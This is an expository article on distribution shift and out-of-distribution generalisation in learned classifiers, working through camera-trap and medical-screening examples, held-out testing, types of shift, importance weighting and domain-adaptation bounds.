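# Out-of-distribution generalisation, distribution shift and the reliability of learned classifiers

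## How a classifier is trained and tested

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "spam" or "not spam" for an email, or "tumour" or "no tumour" for a tissue slide. A learned classifier gets its rule from examples that people have already labelled, instead of from instructions that a programmer wrote. Its developers test it on further examples of the same kind and put it to use if it scores well enough. The emails or slides it then processes may differ from the ones it learned from, a difference that researchers call a distribution shift. Out-of-distribution generalisation means classifying inputs correctly even though the training data barely covered inputs of that sort. Both ideas start from the ordinary theory of training and testing, which works well as long as one assumption about the source of the examples holds.

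Camera traps provide an example. Ecologists fix these heat- or motion-activated cameras in one spot in the wild to record passing animals. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) describes how biologists collect the memory cards once a month and experts then sort the photographs by hand, naming the species and removing the empty frames triggered by wind or rising heat. This sorting takes long enough to limit the size of a study, so a program that could name the animals would be useful. The paper uses 57,868 photographs from 20 cameras in the American Southwest, each labelled with one of 15 classes, such as "coyote" or "bird", or marked as empty.

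### Inputs, labels and distributions

The input, x, is a photograph, which the program receives as a list of numbers. At the resolution Beery and her co-authors used, 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values each, the list has about 268,000 numbers. The label, y, is the correct class. The classifier is a function f that turns x into a predicted label f(x), and a loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad that prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Training normally uses a smoother loss, the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. Cross-entropy changes gradually as the program's settings change, so an algorithm can reduce it by adjusting those settings in small steps.

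The theory treats each photograph and its label as a random draw from a joint distribution P(X, Y). This distribution combines how often each kind of photograph turns up, P(X), with how likely each label is for a given photograph, P(Y | X). Nobody knows P for a real camera. It depends on the lens, the vegetation, the season and which animals live nearby.

Any one exact photograph is so improbable that it is more useful to work with probability density. The density p(x) describes how thickly probability lies around the point x, and adding it up over a region gives the probability of drawing a photograph from that region. The support of the distribution is the region where p(x) is above zero. A finite sample cannot show exactly where the support ends. If none of 10,000 independent photographs shows snow, snowy photographs may lie outside the support, or they may have a probability of up to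 about 0.03% (at 95% confidence) and not have been drawn. In either case, the sample provides no evidence about how well the classifier performs on snowy photographs.

A domain is a source of data with its own distribution. For camera traps, the natural choice is to treat each camera as a domain, since each has its own background, angle and regular animal visitors. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a collection of datasets for studying distribution shift, describes the training distribution as a weighted mixture of domains. If camera A supplied 70% of the training photographs and camera B the other 30%, the training distribution is 0.7 times A's distribution plus 0.3 times B's, and every other camera has weight zero.

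### Training

The quantity that an ecologist would like to make small is the population risk, the expected loss on a new draw from P:

R(f, P) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], with (X, Y) a random draw from P.

With the 0-or-1 loss this is just the error rate, and accuracy is one minus it. Developers cannot compute it, because they do not know P. What they can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the n labelled photographs they have:

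R̂(f) = (1/n) · [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)].

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which means choosing, from all the classifiers a given program can represent, one that makes this average as small as possible. In a neural network, this means setting the weights, which are adjustable numbers, often many millions of them. The training algorithm takes a small batch of photographs, computes how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats these steps many thousands of times.

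Every training photograph counts equally in the average, so a species that appears in five of ten thousand photographs has almost no influence on the result.

A low empirical risk is weak evidence of a low population risk, because the algorithm chose f for doing well on those n photographs. In the extreme case, f memorises the training labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, describes experiments in which Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned labels to real images. Deep networks still fit the training labels almost perfectly, though there was no rule to learn and accuracy on new images stayed at chance.

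### The held-out test

The remedy is to set some labelled photographs aside before training and score the finished classifier on those. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. Each step in explaining why the trick works uses an assumption.

Suppose the developers have settled on f and only then look at n test photographs. Let Zᵢ be 1 if f is wrong on the i-th of them and 0 if it is right. Each test photograph is a draw from P, and f does not depend on it, so the expected value of Zᵢ is exactly R(f, P). The test error is the average of the Zᵢ and therefore has the same expected value. If the draws are also independent, lucky and unlucky ones tend to cancel, and the standard deviation of the average is

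√(R(1 − R)/n), where R is short for R(f, P).

Statisticians call these two conditions the independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) assumption. "Independent" means that one example gives no information about the others, and "identically distributed" means that every example comes from the same P.

If a classifier labels 90% of 10,000 test photographs correctly, the standard deviation of its measured accuracy is about √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000) = 0.003, or 0.3 percentage points. For a sample this large, measured accuracy closely follows a bell curve, 95% of which lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre, so the margin of error is 1.96 × 0.3, or about 0.6 points. The developers can report an accuracy between 89.4% and 90.6%, using a procedure that gives a range containing the true accuracy about 95 times in 100.

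Hoeffding's inequality, which Zhao uses as the basis for his chapter on generalisation, gives a looser guarantee but avoids the bell-curve approximation. It says that the probability of the test error differing from the true error by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2nε²), whatever the true error is. For 10,000 photographs and 95% confidence, this gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points. Neither calculation depends on the size of the network or how it was built, so held-out testing works even for a classifier that nobody understands, which is a large part of its appeal.

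This guarantee holds only if the test photographs played no part in choosing f. If a team tries a thousand classifiers on one test set and reports the best score, part of that score is luck. If the team fixed all thousand in advance, Hoeffding's inequality could still cover them all, but with a margin of 2.3 points instead of 1.4. The wider margin comes from the union bound, which adds up each classifier's chance of scoring outside the margin. Even this margin no longer applies if the team uses each test score to design the next classifier. Developers therefore usually compare versions on a separate portion of the data, the validation set, and leave the test set for the end.

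Independence also needs care, for example with camera traps. A passing animal triggers a burst of nearly identical frames about a second apart. Suppose that 10,000 test photographs consist of 2,000 bursts of five, and that the classifier gets either all of a burst right or all of it wrong. The test set is then only as informative as 2,000 independent photographs, and the margin of error grows from 0.6 to 1.3 points. The problem is worse if frames from one burst end up in both the training and test sets, because the classifier can then score well by matching near-duplicates. Koh and colleagues keep each burst together in their camera-trap dataset, and Beery and her co-authors did the same when separating training from validation data.

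### A camera at a new site

Now suppose the ecologists buy another camera, set it up in the next valley and run the same classifier on its photographs. These come from a different distribution, Q. The test at the old site was sound, and its average still has expected value R(f, P). But the ecologists now need R(f, Q), and the step that fails is the one that treated the two as the same number. The gap between the test error and the error that matters splits into two parts:

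R̂(f) − R(f, Q) = [R̂(f) − R(f, P)] + [R(f, P) − R(f, Q)], where R̂(f) is now the error on the test photographs.

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the test set grows. The second does not contain n. Zhao calls it, with the sign reversed, the price of changing distributions. With a million test photographs from the old site, the margin on the accuracy there would fall from 0.6 to 0.06 points, but the developers would know no more than before about the accuracy at the new site. A thousand independent labelled photographs from the new site would be far more useful to them, even with a margin of around two or three points.

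A classifier's error can be much higher at places it was not trained on. Beery and her co-authors trained on photographs from ten of their cameras, then tested on photographs taken on different days by the same cameras and on photographs from nine cameras not used in training. With empty frames removed, the error was 19.06% at the familiar sites and 41.04% at the new ones. Cropping each photograph to the animal, which removes most of the background, lowered both figures, but the error still more than doubled, from 8.14% to 19.56%. Sampling error on test sets of this size is far too small to explain these gaps. Beery and her co-authors think the species mix probably doesn't explain them either, because it was similar overall at the two groups of sites. On cropped images, accuracy at the new sites rose only slightly with more data from the training sites, from 80.6% with a quarter of the training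 photographs per site to 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them.

These results are from 2018, and classifiers have improved a great deal since, though unevenly across sites. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested BioCLIP 2, a large model trained on images and text about living things, on 546 camera traps without site-specific training, giving it a list of the species expected at each one. Accuracy, averaged over species, exceeded 90% at 161 cameras and lay between 50% and 80% at another 162. The average over all 546 is little help in predicting how accurate the model will be at a new camera, and the paper lists this prediction as an open question.

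Something like the original argument still holds if the cameras are themselves a random sample from all the places where ecologists might put one. Testing on held-out cameras then estimates the average accuracy at a new camera, though only for places like the ones in the sample. The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the number of cameras, however many photographs each takes. Beery and her co-authors had nine test sites, and Koh and colleagues, with a larger dataset, had 48.

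The distribution of images from a fixed camera changes over time as leaves fall and animals migrate. Beery and her co-authors trained on even-numbered days and tested on odd-numbered ones, because splitting the record at a single date would have mixed seasonal change into their comparison. This was a sensible way to isolate the effect of location, but a working classifier always runs on images taken after the ones it learned from. Jeon and colleagues tested that case and found marked changes in both backgrounds and species between consecutive intervals at the same camera.

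### What reliability means

*Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines reliability as a model's ability to work consistently across real-world settings, borrowing the term from the branch of engineering that deals with risk and fault tolerance. A reliable classifier must be right, give a usable warning when it may be wrong, and have no group of inputs on which it fails unnoticed. High accuracy on a held-out test set is evidence of the first, under the conditions already described, but poor evidence of the other two.

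The warning usually comes from the classifier's confidence, the probability it assigns to its top answer. A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80% of the photographs it labels with 80% confidence are labelled correctly. Calibration lets ecologists accept the confident answers and check the rest by hand, but this fails if confidence stays high where accuracy has dropped. At one of the new sites in the 2018 study, the network labelled a bobcat as "cat" in all three frames of a burst, with an average confidence of 0.82. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) measured the same problem more broadly by testing image classifiers on varieties of a category that were missing from the training data, much like testing a classifier on herons after it had learned "bird" from jays and quail. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three datasets, while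 average confidence fell by at most 16. On the unfamiliar varieties, confidence was between 64% and 90%, and accuracy was between 30% and 70%.

Failures on a group go unnoticed because a single accuracy figure is an average. A classifier that gets all 100 ocelot photographs wrong in a test set of 10,000 can still score 99%. In the camera-trap data of Koh and colleagues, about 35% of the photographs are empty, so a program that always answered "empty" would be right about a third of the time without recognising any animals. For this reason they mainly report macro F1, which scores each species on both missed animals and false identifications, then averages the scores with equal weight for every species, however rare. Average accuracy fell from 75.7% on familiar cameras to 71.6% on new ones, while macro F1 fell from 47.0 to 31.0. Some of the difference may come from which species and how many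 empty frames happened to be in each test set.

*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026) recommends documenting performance separately for each subgroup, partly because this can expose bias against some of them. This requires choosing the subgroups beforehand and having enough examples of each. If a classifier labels 90 of 100 ocelot photographs correctly, the margin of error on its accuracy for ocelots is about 6 percentage points, ten times the margin on the full test set.

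## Distribution shift and out-of-distribution generalisation are different questions

When ecologists use a classifier on photographs from a camera in the next valley, the distribution changes from P to Q, and some of the new photographs may also show things that the training set hardly contained, such as snow. Either problem can occur without the other, and the remedies differ, though people often treat them as one problem.

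### What can change between training and use

Besides splitting into P(X) and P(Y | X), the joint distribution also splits the other way round:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y).

In the second split, one first draws a label, say "coyote", and then a photograph of a coyote. Most names for kinds of shift specify which factor changes and which stays the same.

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not ("covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable). The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs on grass that then receives one of a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, for which the correct label is still "dog".

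Under label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. During a flu epidemic, a larger share of a doctor's patients have flu, but the disease produces the same symptoms as before. Researchers often create label shift on purpose. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) describes a case where the training set has a few common classes and many rare ones, while the test set has roughly equal numbers of examples from each class.

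Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X), so the same input has a different label or a different probability of the same label. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) trained a classifier to predict whether a person had a job, using West Virginia census records from which they had deliberately omitted education. Accuracy fell from 70% to 61% when they applied it to Maryland. Education affects employment, and people in Maryland tend to have more of it, so two people with identical records could have different chances of being employed depending on their state.

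Subpopulation shift changes only the proportions of a mixture. For example, one camera's share of the photographs may rise from 30% to 80% while the distribution of photographs from each camera stays the same.

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes that were absent from training. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier for dogs and cats that is shown a photograph of a fox. Neither label is correct, so the best it can do is flag the photograph as unfamiliar. Usage of the term varies a good deal. Tamang and colleagues apply it to any change in P(Y | X), which would cover the employment data as well as the fox, and Zhao applies it to changes in a hidden factor that the inputs may not clearly reveal.

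These categories overlap. By Bayes' rule, P(Y | X) = P(X | Y) · P(Y) / P(X), so a label shift normally changes P(Y | X) too. For example, a patient with a given fever is more likely to have flu during the epidemic. Label shift differs from the other categories in assuming that P(X | Y) has stayed fixed. Zhao thinks the most common mistake in this area is naming a shift without checking whether the assumption about what stayed fixed is plausible.

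Whether a shift is in P(X) or P(Y | X) can also depend on which inputs the developers recorded. When Cai and colleagues added education to the West Virginia records and retrained the model, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. The people and their jobs were the same, but much of what had looked like a change in P(Y | X) was now a change in P(X), because Maryland had more people with a high level of education.

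### Two questions, four combinations

A distribution shift is a relation between two distributions. Either P and Q differ or they do not, and this has nothing to do with the classifier. Out-of-distribution generalisation concerns a classifier's accuracy on inputs from a region where P puts little or no probability, whether or not anything has changed since training. If U is such a region, the error in use is

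R(f, Q) = Q(U) · (error inside U) + (1 − Q(U)) · (error outside U),

where Q(U) is the share of inputs in use that fall in U, and both error rates are for inputs and labels drawn from Q. Out-of-distribution generalisation is about the error inside U. A shift can do harm by sending more inputs into U, but it can also raise the error outside U, where training examples were plentiful. And if there is no shift at all, Q(U) equals P(U), which is small but need not be zero. Camera traps can produce all four combinations.

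| | Familiar inputs only | Some unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **No shift** | New photographs of common scenes from the old cameras | Snow at the old cameras, as rare in use as in training |
| **Shift** | The same kinds of photographs in new proportions | A new camera that records backgrounds or species missing from the training set |

Ordinary testing handles the top-left case well, and most people who worry about a new site are thinking of the bottom-right case. The other two are less obvious but easy to work through with numbers.

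### A shift with only familiar inputs

A hypothetical medical test has a sensitivity of 90% (90% of ill people test positive) and a specificity of 90% (90% of healthy people test negative). Its developers measured these rates on a group in which half the people were ill. A clinic then uses the test to screen a population in which 5% are ill.

Of 10,000 people in the developers' population, 5,000 are ill and 4,500 of those test positive. So do 500 of the 5,000 healthy people, which means 90% of the 5,000 positive results are right. Of 10,000 people at the clinic, 500 are ill and 450 of those test positive. So do 950 of the 9,500 healthy people, which means only 32% of the 1,400 positive results are right. The calculation is shorter in odds, because a positive result multiplies the odds of illness by 0.9/0.1 = 9 in both populations. The odds rise from 1 to 1 to 9 to 1 in the developers' population,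 and from 1 to 19 to 9 to 19 at the clinic.

Accuracy is 90% in both places, since the test gives the right result for 9,000 of 10,000 people in each. The accuracies match because the example uses equal sensitivity and specificity. With 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, accuracy would fall from 90% to 85.5%.

All the inputs here are familiar. The developers trained the test on thousands of ill and thousands of healthy people, and more data of the same kind would not help the clinic. Yet at 5% prevalence the test is less accurate than a program that labels everyone healthy, which would be right 95% of the time. If the clinic knows its prevalence, it can correct the odds by hand or have the developers reweight their old data, without adding new patients to the training set.

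This relies on P(X | Y) staying fixed, which it might not in a real clinic. Screening may include people at an earlier stage of the disease, with weaker signs, so that sensitivity falls below 90%. If the developers' group contained few such patients, the clinic has both problems.

### Unfamiliar inputs without a shift

Now suppose the classifier runs on the same cameras that took its training photographs, and P and Q are identical, but 0.1% of photographs show snow. A training set of 10,000 photographs will contain about 10 snowy ones. If the classifier is wrong on 60% of snowy photographs, those errors add 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006, or 0.06 percentage points, to its overall error rate.

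A held-out test would not reveal this. For a classifier with 90% accuracy and 10,000 test photographs, the margin of error on the accuracy is about 0.6 points, ten times the snow's entire contribution. The test set would hold about 10 snowy photographs. If the developers thought to pick them out, they would find perhaps six errors, with a margin on that rate of around 30 points either way. Narrowing the margin to 5 points would take about 370 snowy photographs, which would mean 370,000 test photographs chosen at random. Collecting snowy photographs deliberately would be much less work, but someone would first have to think of testing the classifier on snow.

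Gaps can also arise by chance. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, describes "holes" in a training set, such as breeds that happen to be missing from a collection of cats and dogs. A breed that makes up 0.01% of the distribution has a 37% chance of not appearing among 10,000 independent examples. The breed still lies within the support of P, and the guarantee for the average test score still holds.

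Whether this matters depends on how the rare cases are distributed. A million photographs would produce about 600 errors on snow, which an ecologist counting common species across the whole region could ignore. But if nearly all the snow falls at one mountain site, the classifier fails there for much of the winter. The researcher who works at that site faces a shift from the pooled cameras to her own, even though the pool has not changed.

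### Telling the two apart when accuracy falls

In practice, developers see a single figure, the drop in accuracy. Cai and colleagues built a method for splitting it up, for cases where at least some labelled data from the new distribution are available. They train a second classifier to guess whether an input came from the old data or the new. Inputs on which it cannot tell are common to both, and by giving these more weight the method approximates a shared distribution S, with density proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)). Let R_P(x) be the expected loss at input x if labels follow P, and R_Q(x) the expected loss if they follow Q. With E_S, E_P and E_Q for averages over inputs from each distribution, the rise in loss is

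R(f, Q) − R(f, P) = [E_S R_P − E_P R_P] + [E_S R_Q − E_S R_P] + [E_Q R_Q − E_S R_Q].

The brackets give, in order, the effects of familiar but harder inputs becoming more common, of labels changing for the same inputs, and of inputs that were rare or absent in training. The second bracket compares labels only over the shared distribution because R_P(x) is undefined at inputs that P never produces. Covariate shift has a related limit. It assumes that P(Y | X) is stable, but the training data cannot be used to check this outside the support of P.

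Cai and colleagues tried the method on employment records skewed towards young people, who are easier to predict because most are still in school. In one version, the training data contained only people aged 25 or under. Accuracy on the general population was 66%, and the method attributed most of the loss to inputs that were rare or absent in training. Fitting a new model on additional records from all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In the other version, young people were merely over-represented. Accuracy was 69%, and more of the loss came from familiar but harder inputs. Reweighting the existing records raised accuracy to 80%.

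Both versions are covariate shifts in the same variable, so the developers could not have worked out from the type of shift whether they needed to collect more data. The two experiments began with different training sets, so their final accuracies do not show that reweighting is the better remedy in general. Cai and colleagues admit that the division between familiar and rare inputs is somewhat arbitrary, because it depends on the choice of S.

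*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a theoretical counterpart, for a learner that knows the true labelling rule is one of a finite list. If the training distribution gives every possible input some probability, enough examples will, with high probability, make the error as small as one likes, however different the distribution in use. This is because any two different rules disagree on some input, and the training data will eventually include one. But if the training distribution may leave inputs out, then for any list of three or more rules there are training distributions on which every learner fails, because two rules can agree on every input the learner receives in training and disagree on inputs that matter in use. For example, a model trained on five-digit addition may fit all its training data and still fail on six digits.

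In this setting, distribution shift does not by itself prevent a learner with unlimited data from generalising, but missing support does. Real learners have limited data, and they need more examples as the informative inputs become rarer. This is a good reason to count rare inputs as unfamiliar, along with those that cannot occur in training.

### What researchers mean by "out-of-distribution"

The literature does not consistently distinguish between these questions. Tamang and colleagues call test data out-of-distribution whenever its joint distribution differs from that of the training data. By this definition, all the patients at the screening clinic are out-of-distribution, even though the developers had thousands like them. The snowy photographs from the old cameras count as in-distribution, although the classifier learned from only ten. At the other extreme, *Out-of-Support Generalisation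 via Weight-Space Sequence Modelling* (2026) studies only inputs where the training density is zero, and gives this problem its own name. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, notes that some researchers reserve "out-of-distribution" for entirely new classes, while others include changes of style, context or domain.

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-distribution' Is and Is Not*, reject defining the term simply as a difference in distribution. They separate transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions, and ask researchers to say which kinds of shift their work covers. The complement of a distribution is most naturally read as whatever it leaves out, so that type would be closest to the narrow usage. Farquhar and Gal worry that people may believe they have made progress on out-of-distribution data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. *Types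 of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) provides some evidence that the type of shift matters. It compared the two main approaches to detecting unfamiliar text on 14 pairs of datasets, and found that they behaved differently depending on whether the background or the meaning had changed.

A third position is that the distinction depends on the observer. In *Deceptive Risk Minimization*, Majumdar (2025) observes that out-of-distribution and in-distribution generalisation are the same for someone who cannot detect any shift in a sequence of data. His example is a warehouse robot that places objects in a container while the lighting, the objects and the backdrop change. A supervisor who records only success or failure, and finds a steady low rate of failure, has no sign that anything has changed. Majumdar calls a sequence "practically iid" with respect to a given shift detector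 if that detector detects no shift in it.

The screening clinic fits this idea well. An observer who logs only whether each result was right sees 90% accuracy before and after the move, so cannot detect the change. One who logs positive results would see them drop from 50% to 14%, and would notice within a few dozen patients. But the idea does not help with scarce data. The photographs at the old cameras are independent draws from an unchanged distribution, so a good detector should report no shift even while the classifier misclassifies most of the snow photographs.

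The case for the narrow usage is that it picks out the inputs for which evidence is missing. On the broad definition, almost every real use of a classifier is out-of-distribution, because no two hospitals or cameras have exactly the same distribution, so the term conveys little about how hard the task is. But the narrow boundary is hard to draw, because a finite sample does not show where the support ends. The support is also not always the right boundary. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) points out that a little noise could take an image off the surface on which real images lie, though probably no one would want to call such an image unfamiliar.

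We can't judge whether an input is familiar by checking if it lies in the convex hull of the training data, the set of all weighted averages of training examples, either. According to *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022), which cites work by Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, new images almost never lie in this hull, even ordinary test photographs that everyone would consider in-distribution.

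*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) describes a different defect of density thresholds, which is that the inputs they flag depend on the coordinates used. Suppose the brightness of photographs, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that its density is 1 everywhere in that range, and that inputs with a density below 0.6 count as unfamiliar. No photograph is then unfamiliar. If the software stores x² instead, the density becomes 1/(2x), and the brightest sixth of the photographs count as unfamiliar, though they contain the same information as before.

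The probability of a region, such as "photographs with snow", is the same in any coordinates, but it depends on the choice of region. Any single photograph belongs to some region so small that its probability is negligible, so a claim that an input is unfamiliar is only as meaningful as the choice of region behind it. I know of no way to resolve this without judging which differences matter for the task.

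The broad usage also has advantages. "P and Q differ" is an exact statement that needs no threshold or grouping, and anyone with samples from both can test it. The broad usage covers harm like that at the clinic, where no input was unfamiliar, as well as inputs that an attacker has altered. For text, it may be the only workable option at present. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024), which adopts the broad definition, states that a mathematical description of out-of-distribution data in natural language "remains elusive". Experimenters can still change the distribution in a controlled way, for instance by making the strings in a task longer.

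In reinforcement learning, a program learns by acting and receiving rewards. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, keep the broad meaning but want authors to state which part of this process changed, such as what the program observes or how its surroundings respond, and whether it changed before or during use. A method that copes with new colours and lighting may not cope with new physics. They also describe a program that learns from a fixed record of past actions and then chooses actions that the record barely covers. Its surroundings work as they did before, and they class the difficulty as a data coverage problem.

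## What can be guaranteed when training and deployment differ

A held-out test supports a guarantee only about the training distribution P. To guarantee anything about the deployment distribution Q, developers have to assume something about how P and Q are related, no matter how much training data they have.

### Two worlds with the same training data

Suppose a classifier is trained to decide whether a photograph contains an animal, using photographs from sites where it never snows. Imagine two worlds that differ only in the labels of snowy photographs, which are ordinary in the first world and reversed in the second. Because no training photograph shows snow, the training data have the same distribution in both worlds, so a learner will produce the same classifier in both. On any snowy photograph, this classifier is right in one world and wrong in the other. Its error rates on snow therefore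 add up to 100%, and in at least one world it mislabels at least half of the snowy photographs. If 30% of deployment photographs show snow, its total error in that world is at least 15%.

More training photographs would not help. Neither would unlabelled photographs from the snowy site, because the two worlds contain the same photographs and differ only in the labels. Assuming covariate shift does not help either, because the assumption holds in both worlds, with each photograph having the same label in training as in deployment. The general reason is that P and Q may not overlap at all (Kalai and Kanade, 2021, *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*).

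The second world is absurd, because a coyote in snow is still a coyote, and a classifier that has learned the animal's shape may well recognise it. The argument shows only that success on snow depends on a fact about the world that is missing from the training data, and on the learner happening to extend its rule in the right direction. A guarantee has to include such a fact as an assumption, and the right assumption is hard to choose. Zhao points out that if the set of possible deployment distributions is broad enough to include arbitrary labels, the task is impossible, while a narrow set may leave out the shift that actually occurs. The alternative is to let the classifier decline some inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on programs that learn to act by imitation, arrives at the same two options.

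### Weighting the training examples

If P gives some probability to every kind of input that occurs in deployment, and P(Y | X) stays the same, developers can correct for the shift. Let r(x) be the expected loss of f at input x, which is the same under P and Q because the labels follow the same rule. Then

R(f, Q) = ∫ q(x) r(x) dx = ∫ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · r(x) dx = E_P[w(X) · ℓ(f(X), Y)], where w(x) = q(x)/p(x).

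The second step multiplies and divides by p(x), so p(x) must be above zero wherever q(x) is. For a classifier fixed in advance, the expected value of the weighted average loss on examples from P is then R(f, Q). This is importance weighting, which goes back to Shimodaira (2000). *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes its use in training, where the learner minimises the weighted average instead of the plain one.

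The correction can be expensive. Suppose that 99% of the training distribution lies in region A and 1% in region B, while deployment inputs come equally from both. An example from A gets a weight of 0.5/0.99, or about 0.505, and one from B gets 0.5/0.01 = 50. A typical sample of 1,000 contains 990 examples from A and 10 from B, and each group has a total weight of 500, so half of the estimate rests on 10 examples. The effective sample size measures the loss of precision:

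(Σw)² / Σw² = 1,000² / (990 × 0.505² + 10 × 50²) ≈ 40.

If the error rate is the same in both regions, the weighted estimate is about as precise as a plain average over 40 labelled deployment examples. At 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, compared with 1.9 points for 1,000 examples from Q.

When a share b of the training distribution lies in B, the effective sample size of n training examples is about 4nb(1 − b). If b is 0.1%, 1,000 examples give an effective sample size of about 4, and this falls to zero as b does. At b = 0 the weight for B would be 0.5/0, which is undefined, and the two-worlds argument applies to the whole of B. The software may not warn of this, because if no training example comes from B and the weights are rescaled to average 1, the weighted error is just the error in A.

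*PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation* (2017) gives the part of Q outside the support of P its own term, which weighting cannot reduce. Other theoretical work rules out extreme weights by assuming that q(x)/p(x) never exceeds some constant M, although this is an assumption about the inputs that developers have seen least. Under this assumption, the effective sample size is at least roughly n/M, or 20 in the example, where M is 50.

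Developers rarely know p or q, and for images they cannot estimate either well. They can estimate the ratio with a classifier that separates training inputs from deployment inputs, like the one Cai and colleagues used. If the classifier learned from equal numbers of each and gives an input probability c of coming from deployment, that input's weight is c/(1 − c). A small error in c changes the weight most when the weight is already large. For example, raising c from 0.98 to 0.99 raises the weight from 49 to 99.

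### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, P(X | Y) stays fixed and the weights w(y) = q(y)/p(y) depend only on the label, so each class needs one number instead of a ratio of densities over images. In the hypothetical medical test, half of the developers' group was ill but only 5% of the clinic's patients are, so ill examples get a weight of 0.1 and healthy ones 1.9. After weighting, a thousand of the developers' examples have an effective sample size of about 550.

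The clinic can also correct a classifier's output without retraining it, by multiplying the probability of each class by its weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1. For an output of 90% ill, this gives the same 32% chance of illness as the calculation with odds.

The clinic can estimate its prevalence, π, without diagnoses. With 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the share of positive results is 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π) = 0.1 + 0.8π. If 14% of results are positive, π is (0.14 − 0.1)/0.8 = 5%. With more classes there is one such equation per class, and the coefficients come from error rates on held-out training data. Dividing by 0.8 enlarges the sampling error. With 1,000 patients, the margin is 2.2 percentage points on the share of positives and 2.7 on the prevalence. If the test were little better than guessing, the divisor would be close to zero and the estimate would be too imprecise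 to be useful.

The formula can give the wrong prevalence if P(X | Y) has also changed. If sensitivity at the clinic is only 70%, then 13% of results are positive, and the formula gives a prevalence of 3.75% when it is actually 5%. Someone who knows only the share of positives would have no reason to doubt this estimate.

### A bound that does not need overlap

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, assumed nothing about the ratio of densities. They considered tasks with two labels and a fixed class H of classifiers, such as all linear ones, and proved that every f in H satisfies

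R(f, Q) ≤ R(f, P) + ½ d_HΔH(P, Q) + λ.

The first term is the error on the training distribution, which a held-out test measures. Two classifiers in H may disagree on a different share of inputs from P than from Q, and the second term, half the HΔH-divergence, is the largest such difference over all pairs. The last term, λ, is the smallest value of R(h, P) + R(h, Q) over all h in H, so it is small only if some classifier in H would do well on both distributions.

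To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier that achieves λ. On Q, f can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement on Q exceeds the rate on P by at most half the divergence. On P, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most R(f, P) + R(h*, P). Adding these up gives the bound. If f has 5% error on P, half the divergence is 10 percentage points, and h* has errors of 2% and 3% on the two distributions, then the error of f on Q is at most 20%.

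The divergence depends only on inputs, so developers can estimate it without labels. Ben-David and colleagues preferred it to the largest difference in probability over all possible regions, which nobody can estimate accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. But their estimate needs a lot of data. The allowance for sampling error is 4√((2d·log(2m) + log(2/δ))/m). Here m is the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution, δ is the permitted chance of failure, and d is the VC dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For d = 100, m = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the allowance is 1.78, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. With m = 1,000,000 it is 0.22.

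Computing the divergence is also hard. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023) note in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* that all known algorithms take exponential time, even for linear classifiers. In practice, developers train a classifier to separate the two sets of inputs and use its error to approximate the divergence. If training misses the pair of classifiers with the largest gap, the approximation is too low, and the supposed upper bound may be below the true error.

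### Why λ stays hidden

Developers cannot check λ without labels from Q. In one example, the inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, with the odd numbers used for training and the even numbers for deployment. H contains every rule with a single cut-off, whichever side it labels 1. In training, numbers above 500 have the label 1 and the others 0. Two cut-off rules disagree either on a run of consecutive numbers or on everything outside one. In both cases, the counts of odd and even numbers differ by at most one, so half the divergence is at most 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points.

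The same labelled odd numbers and unlabelled even numbers can come from two different worlds. In one, the even numbers follow the same rule as the odd ones, and λ is 0. In the other, they follow the opposite rule, so λ is close to 1, and a classifier with perfect training accuracy is wrong on almost every deployment input.

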